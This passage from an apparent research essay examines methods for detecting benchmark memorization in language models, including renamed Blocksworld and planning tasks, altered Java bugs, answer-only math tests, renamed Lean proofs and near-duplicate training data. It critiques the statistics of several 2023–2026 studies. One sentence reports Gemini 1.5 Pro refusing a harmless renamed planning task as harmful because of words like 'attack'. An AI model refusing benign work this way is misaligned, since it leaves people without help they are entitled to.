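Outsiders cannot control the pretraining of a commercial model, and doing so for a large open one is expensive. A cheaper approach is to check whether the items a model seems to have memorized best are also the ones it stops solving once they are altered. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, using faulty Java functions that models had to fix. They replaced names with natural synonyms, such as "result" for "total", and made small structural changes, such as rewriting one kind of loop as another. Each model received ten prompts for each version of each bug.

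All seven models did worse on altered versions of bugs from Defects4J, a long-established collection. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the four open models, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the original file. Among the more probable half of the files, drops tended to be larger when the probability was higher. The rank correlations (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) were 0.30 for Gemma 2, 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.40 for StarCoder2. The StarCoder2 correlation was not statistically significant, because the model fixed so few bugs.

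We would expect this pattern if the models remembered some of the fixes, but it has other possible explanations. Predictable code may also be easier to repair, and a model's success rate can drop further on a bug that it nearly always fixes than on one that it seldom fixes. The drops were largest on the easiest bugs. Comparing only bugs with similar original success rates would help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of easiness. The relation also did not hold among the least probable files, where three models' drops grew again.

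The choice of bugs also exaggerates the drops. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in the original version. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, whatever the names. In ten attempts, it will fix about 65% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those bugs will be about 15%. On the altered versions of those bugs, its success rate will return to 10%, an apparent drop of 5 points even though the changes did not make the task harder.

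This matters most for weak models. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%. If it had a 6.1% chance of success on every bug in both versions, the selection alone would have raised its original score to about 13.1%, so nearly all of its drop could be an artefact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 77.3% on the original versions of its bugs, would gain much less from the selection. Experimenters can avoid the problem by keeping all the items, or by using one set of attempts to choose the items and a fresh set to score them.

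The study's overall drops are also weaker evidence about renaming than they seem, because changing names alone rarely lowered scores, except for Gemma 2. Rearranging nested conditions was the change most consistently linked to lower scores.

For comparison, the researchers also tested the models on newer bugs, from 2023. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on the altered versions, while GPT-4o mini lost 8.7 points. This fits the idea that the models remembered the older collection, but the results cover only 17 bugs for GPT-4o, 37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 for GPT-4o mini. The models' training data also ran until about the end of the period when these bugs appeared, so the models may have seen some of them.

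### Removing the written working

A model that can work out the answers can score well without having memorized the test items, so a high score may not show whether it has memorized them. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, make memorization easier to detect by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. They begin an open model's reply with words that introduce the final answer, so that it has to continue with the answer itself, and they tell commercial models to give only the answer.

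They then compare the original questions with altered ones that need the same steps but have new wording and numbers. Unlike renaming, changing the numbers makes a remembered answer wrong. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on questions from the GSM8K training set, which the model's developers say they used, and on GSM1K, a similar collection that appeared after the model was trained.

| Questions | Original | New wording only | New wording and numbers |
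|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer only | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| GSM8K, with working | 95.8% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| GSM1K, answer only | 23.5% | Not tested | 22.0% |

When the model answered without writing out its working, it scored 12.4 points higher on questions from its training than on the altered ones. Most of this advantage remained after the questions were reworded, so that part did not depend on recognising the exact text. The advantage disappeared when the model wrote out its working.

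When the model writes out its working, it scores equally on the original and altered questions, which Lan and colleagues take as evidence that the altered questions are no harder. This evidence is weak, because a difference in difficulty would hardly show when the model solves about 96% of both sets. The GSM1K result is more convincing, because the same kind of alteration lowered the model's score by only 1.5 points on questions it had not seen.

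They also ran an experiment with known exposure, training the same model on paraphrases of half the problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics. They then tested it without letting it write out its working. Its score fell from 26.1% on the original problems to 17.5% on altered ones in that half, and from 13.8% to 12.3% in the other half. The drops were 8.6 and 1.5 points, so the difference in differences is 7.1 points. With 2,172 problems in each half, this result is far more precise than those for TLA+. However, it compares different problems in one model, whereas *ALIAS* compares the same tasks in two copies of a model.

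Lan and colleagues applied the method to commercial models and reported a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. This score starts from a 50% chance of contamination and gives the highest probability that the statistical result could support, so a *p* of 0.05 becomes 0.71. GPT-4o scored 0.98 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.86 on the test part of GSM8K. GPT-5.1 scored about 0.55 on both, so the test found almost no evidence of contamination, though the model may still have seen the questions.

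The method also relies on commercial models following the instruction not to reason, but, as with GPT-5 on MatheMagic, a model may reason before its visible reply begins. It works better with changed numbers than with renamed symbols, because new symbols are harder to translate without reasoning.

Results from different detection methods can also seem to conflict because they cover different parts of a benchmark. Lan and colleagues found little sign that Qwen3 had memorised GSM8K. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, classed 28.2% of its problems as memorised by Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates the benchmark. They counted a problem as memorised if the model gave it a lower probability after being shown other GSM8K problems. Lan and colleagues tested only the held-out part of GSM8K, while Senatorov and colleagues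 used about 7,000 problems, far more than that part contains. Most of those problems must have come from the part published for training, so both results could be correct.

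## When the score survives renaming

When a model does about as well on the renamed version as on the original, the drop, (*M* − *M′*) + *C*, is close to zero. Both parts must then be small, unless the old names were misleading the model, as in the trading game. This is evidence that the score does not depend on the particular names, but memory may still have contributed to it.

Memory can survive a change of names in three ways:

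- **The model recognises the task from its structure.** A puzzle in which someone pushes objects around a grid and can never pull them is Sokoban, whatever the objects are called.
- **The model restores the old names.** It translates the task into familiar terms, as with digits, and works on that version.
- **The model recalls a method that needs no names.** Someone who has learned to prove facts about numbers by induction can do the same when the numbers have strange names.

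Recalling a method in this way counts as reasoning under the definition used here. *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of writing programs in the logical query language Datalog, similarly treats knowing the shape of a standard program as ordinary competence. It also notes that its search for contamination cannot rule out recall of a program's structure under new names.

A model can also still recall particular answers after renaming. When Le and colleagues changed both the inputs and the names in published programs, GPT-4o still gave some of the old outputs. They judged the probability that these matches occurred by chance to be negligible.

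Planning offers the longest record of scores under renaming, because researchers have used similar disguises on several generations of models.

### Blocksworld from GPT-4 to o1

In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time to build a required stack. Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand holds the block. A solver needs only these preconditions and effects, so the actions' names do not matter.

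In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues renamed the terms in 600 problems that each involved three to five blocks. In one version, "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and the condition that the hand is empty became "harmony". Another version used random strings. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved when the prompts were in ordinary English.

| Prompt | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
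|---|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example that tracks every state | 214 | 54 | Not tested |

They concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching. The scores are consistent with that, but a later experiment suggests that added difficulty explains much of the drop. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 a table translating the misleading words back into the old names. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, even though it had all the information it needed to undo the renaming. It evidently had trouble using the table while it planned, and points lost for that reason belong in *C*.

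A human baseline on the renamed problems would have helped. Fifty people each tried one problem and 39 solved it, but they saw only the original names.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better on the same 600 problems:

| | Original names | Published misleading words | New random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) |
| Average time | 40 seconds | 83 seconds | 111 seconds |

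*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, where o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% when new random strings replaced the original names. So a model can keep about half its score under a kind of renaming that earlier models could not handle.

The researchers made the new strings because the published words might have leaked into o1's training data. The 15-point gap between the two renamed versions doesn't show that they had, because the new version also used random strings instead of words and described the problems in a formal language instead of English. Either change could also have lowered the score.

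In one run with random strings, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it never did with the original names. With misleading words, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, perhaps because of words like "attack".

### Harder tasks and a baseline that ignores names

Five blocks are too few to test current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) uses 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight planning domains. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks, up to 477. The renamed version replaces the names of all actions, conditions and objects with random strings. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools.

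A program called VAL checked the plans. It starts from the initial state, checks that each action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and confirms at the end that the plan reaches the goal. Any valid plan therefore passes, and there is no answer key to rename. This avoids the kind of grading error that lowered scores on the TLA+ tasks.

The researchers also ran three classical planners, which are programs that search for plans using only the logical conditions. Given 30 minutes per task, the best of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks. Renaming does not affect these programs, which supports the premise that both versions need the same steps. But the versions may not be equally easy for a language model, which, unlike a planner, may confuse random strings or get help from a word like "drive". The planners' results therefore can't be used to estimate *C*.

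| Model | Original names | Random strings | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the original tasks than any planner, and it came within three tasks of the best planner after renaming. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the table.

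Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of 14 tasks is small enough that chance might explain it. The results by domain imply at least 18 losses and 4 gains. If there were no others, a sign test would give a *p* of about 0.004. But losses and gains within a domain cancel out in the domain's total, so the true counts may be higher. With 40 losses and 26 gains, the net drop would still be 14, but *p* would be about 0.11.

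Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed, but it wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of the tasks it lost may be ones where it ran out of tokens. The extra reasoning could be translation, slower planning without helpful names, or both. In either case, the original names reduced how much reasoning the model did, even on tasks where it didn't need them to produce a correct plan.

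### Recognising a domain without its names

Gemini's written reasoning is visible, so Corrêa and colleagues could look for signs that it recognised the disguised domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile (robots painting a floor) and Transport (vehicles delivering packages). It never identified the other four: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner.

The opening sentence of the prompt template includes the domain's name, so an experimenter has to replace that name too. Corrêa and colleagues do not list it among the names they replaced, but Gemini's failure to identify four of the domains suggests that they hid it.

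Gemini could have recognized the kind of task and recalled a strategy, though not a stored plan, because the tasks themselves were new. In Blocksworld, it often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known method that works no matter how the symbols are named.

If recognising a domain had protected the score, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have lost fewer tasks in the domains it recognised than in the others, but it lost seven in each group. In the domains it never named, it solved 134 renamed tasks, compared with 141 under the original names. Corrêa and colleagues stress the small losses in the unrecognised domains and reasonably conclude that the model's ability does not come only from recalling domains.

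The equal losses do not show that recognition was useless in the other four domains. The results for the other models suggest why:

| Model | Four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (−7%) | 141 → 134 (−5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (−13%) | 128 → 112 (−13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 56 (−11%) | 98 → 86 (−12%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (−41%) | 132 → 109 (−17%) |
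| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (−76%) | 107 → 81 (−24%) |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share in the four domains that Gemini recognised. Renaming may reduce performance more in those domains, in which case recognition could have helped Gemini avoid a larger loss. But the Gemini models may be better at those domains for some other reason. The totals are too coarse to decide between these explanations, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in Floortile and gained four in Transport.

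If a model does not name a domain, that is also weak evidence that it has not recognised the domain. Gemini could have used what it knew about Miconic, a domain about moving passengers by elevator, without writing the name.

Experimenters could test this more directly by telling the model which domain each renamed task comes from. If recognition helps, this should raise scores in the domains that the model does not identify by itself, and make little difference in the others. They could also invent a new domain and write it once with meaningful names and once with random strings. The model could not have seen that particular domain before.

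### Holding the structure fixed

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi set out to separate a problem's structure from the meaning of its names. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which they found by trying every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. They then gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks while replacing a growing share of the action and condition names with meaningless ones, which left the shortest plans unchanged.

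| Names replaced | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The 95% intervals for the first and last rows barely overlap, although the last two rows differ by a single task. The model never refused. It made more malformed moves and more moves whose preconditions did not hold.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole loss to how easily the model can interpret the names. Their experiment rules out longer plans as the cause, but renaming also changes the tokens, adds unfamiliar strings to keep track of, and removes cues that might help the model recall plans. The 2,048-token limit on answers may also have mattered more with the new names. What they call interpretability therefore includes both lost recall and most of *C*.

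The same study uses a standard formula from classical planning that estimates a task's difficulty by ignoring everything that actions undo. In three domains, the formula's ranking of tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 with their ranking by shortest plan length. An experimenter could use it to build controls by matching newly generated tasks to published ones of similar difficulty.

A model trained narrowly on planning did not keep its score after renaming. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, trained Qwen2-7B on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. The model then solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems of familiar length. With misleading names, it solved none and often repeated irrelevant actions from its training. Its familiarity with the task seems tied to the names, but it also solved none of the problems in two new domains with ordinary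 names, so its skill was narrow in other ways too.

### Renamed proofs

Mathematical proof allows a similar test, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The Natural Number Game is a public series of Lean exercises. Players start with a few basic assumptions about the natural numbers and prove further facts in order, such as that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*.

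*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested five models on 68 of these theorems at six levels of renaming, from no change to complete replacement of the names of definitions, operators, assumptions and theorems. The prompt supplied everything the proof needed, including the earlier theorems. Each model tried every theorem five times at each level.

The table gives *p*-values for differences between the levels.

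| Model | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | Below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | Below 0.0001 |

The two general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, became significantly less accurate. The three reasoning models did not, and Li concludes that they kept the same accuracy. That goes a little further than the test allows, because a *p* above 0.05 means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference, and GPT-5's value is close to that threshold. A confidence interval for each drop would show how large a loss the experiment could have missed.

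All five models took significantly longer on the renamed theorems. Li measured the time between sending a prompt and receiving the reply. That time also depends on how busy the company's servers are, so token counts would be a better measure. Still, the slowdown in every model is consistent with the longer reasoning that Gemini needed for renamed planning tasks.

Li accepts that the renamed game keeps the structure of ordinary arithmetic, so a model might recognise it. None of the models mentioned the underlying theory or tried to restore the old names. But the replies contained only a short plan and the proof, and OpenAI does not show GPT-5's full reasoning.

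Here too, a model could still use its memory of particular proofs after the renaming. Lean's commands for proof steps, such as "induction" and "rw" (rewrite), kept their names. A solution to one of these exercises is largely a sequence of such commands, so a model that remembered the sequence from a published solution could reuse it with the new names given in the prompt. Testing models on new theorems of similar difficulty, in both ordinary and renamed form, would help to show how much this kind of recall contributes to the score.

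### How well models restore lost names

Researchers can directly test whether models can restore the old names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, November 2026) asked three models to recover names in 51 Java projects after standard tools had replaced them with short, meaningless ones. Two of the models predated the projects. The researchers also searched the training data of one of them, OLMo 3.1, and removed the few hundred methods with a distinctive match. The models therefore had to infer most of the names from the code.

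The models seldom recovered the exact original names. Their best result for methods was 16.4%, achieved when a model was given the surrounding class and the methods directly connected to the renamed one. The best result for fields, which store an object's data, was 32.9%. Older tools averaged 1.9%. The models were much better at identifying which names had been replaced, with a best score of 91.6% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

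Many wrong answers were still informative. In one method, Qwen proposed "getResource" for "getURL" and "logger" for "log". Near misses like these restore much of a name's meaning and may be enough to identify a familiar task, even though they would not reproduce the published text. However, names from outside libraries stayed readable in these projects, so the models had clues that a thorough renaming would remove.

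A model can probably restore the original names more easily in a famous task than in unfamiliar code. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that o4-mini translated a disguised planning domain back into ordinary terms. The names' similarity to the originals rose from 0.09 to 0.82, and the share of successful plans from 60% to 98%. The translation was less effective for Blocksworld, though still mostly right. GPT-4 had gained little from a ready-made translation, but o4-mini produced its own and benefited from it.

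When a score survives renaming, the experimenter can ask the model in a separate conversation what the renamed task resembles and what each symbol probably means. If the model answers correctly, the renaming has not hidden the task, and the unchanged score is weak evidence that the model did not rely on memory. If it cannot answer, that is modest evidence that the renaming hid the task. The result from o4-mini shows that a model may be able to recover the original names when asked but not do so unprompted, so a correct answer does not prove that it used them during the test.

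### Near-duplicates in training

Memorized material may also still help a model after renaming because the training data contained the same problems in other forms. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls these semantic duplicates. Such problems have different wording but the same logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. By this definition, a renamed item is a semantic duplicate of the original.

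The researchers searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming site CodeForces. Five of the usual filtering methods together removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates, and seven together removed only 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

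To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained models on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested the models on both halves. On MuSR, which asks questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, Olmo 3's score rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves, whether it had trained on exact copies or semantic duplicates. Training on other material that resembled MuSR barely changed its score. The model had become better at MuSR problems in general, which is task familiarity. Its score on another set of detective puzzles did not improve, but it had started near chance on those.

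A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates, four for each duplicated item among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of the benchmark without duplicates than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse. Four duplicates is realistic for a single item, but because half the benchmark was duplicated, the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples.

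If a gain does not depend on the wording, changing the wording again should not remove it. The original and renamed scores would then both be too high, and the difference between them would be close to zero. Comparing published items with fresh ones would also miss the gain, because a model that has improved on all items of one kind does well on fresh ones too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on only one of the two benchmarks suggests that the skill is narrow.

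It is less certain how far such gains carry over to new symbols, because the researchers always tested on the original items. The closest case is ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver works out who owns what. Some of the duplicates changed the order of the clues and replaced one kind of attribute with another, such as colours with shapes. Training on these altered puzzles left the score unchanged at about 36%. Training on exact copies raised the score on the copied half by 11.5 points, so there was room to improve. However, Olmo 3's training data had already included about half of ZebraLogic, which makes the result hard to generalise.

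### When the renamed test is itself published

A renamed test protects against recall only while its mapping is unfamiliar to the model. Once the mapping is online, later models can train on it and learn that "attack" means picking up a block. *M′* rises and the renaming drop shrinks, so the model appears to have become better at working with new symbols when it may only have learned that one set. Researchers continue to use similar renamings. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), for example, includes a renamed Blocksworld set modelled on the published one.

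The remedy is to make a new mapping for each evaluation. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds 14 new sets of names to the published Blocksworld disguise. Its analysis of the models' internals suggests that reasoning models handle the disguise partly by building representations of the new terms as they work. With 15 sets of names, such a finding need not depend on a single set the models may have seen.

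The published mapping is also worth keeping as a comparison. Suppose a model scores 90% with the original names, 85% with the published mapping and 60% with a new mapping that uses words of the same kind. If the two sets of words are equally difficult, the 25-point difference between the mappings comes from familiarity with the published one. This comparison only works if both mappings use the same prompt format and the same kind of symbol, which was not the case in the o1-preview comparison.

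The experimenter can publish the program that generates the mappings and keep the renamed files offline. A random seed can determine the symbols, as in MatheMagic. The experimenter should choose the seed when running the test, publish it afterwards and use a new one for the next evaluation.

New names do not hide an old problem's structure, so the program should also generate new tasks, as Corrêa and colleagues did. This is easy for block stacking, but someone usually has to write new theorems by hand, and each set is unseen only until it enters a model's training data.
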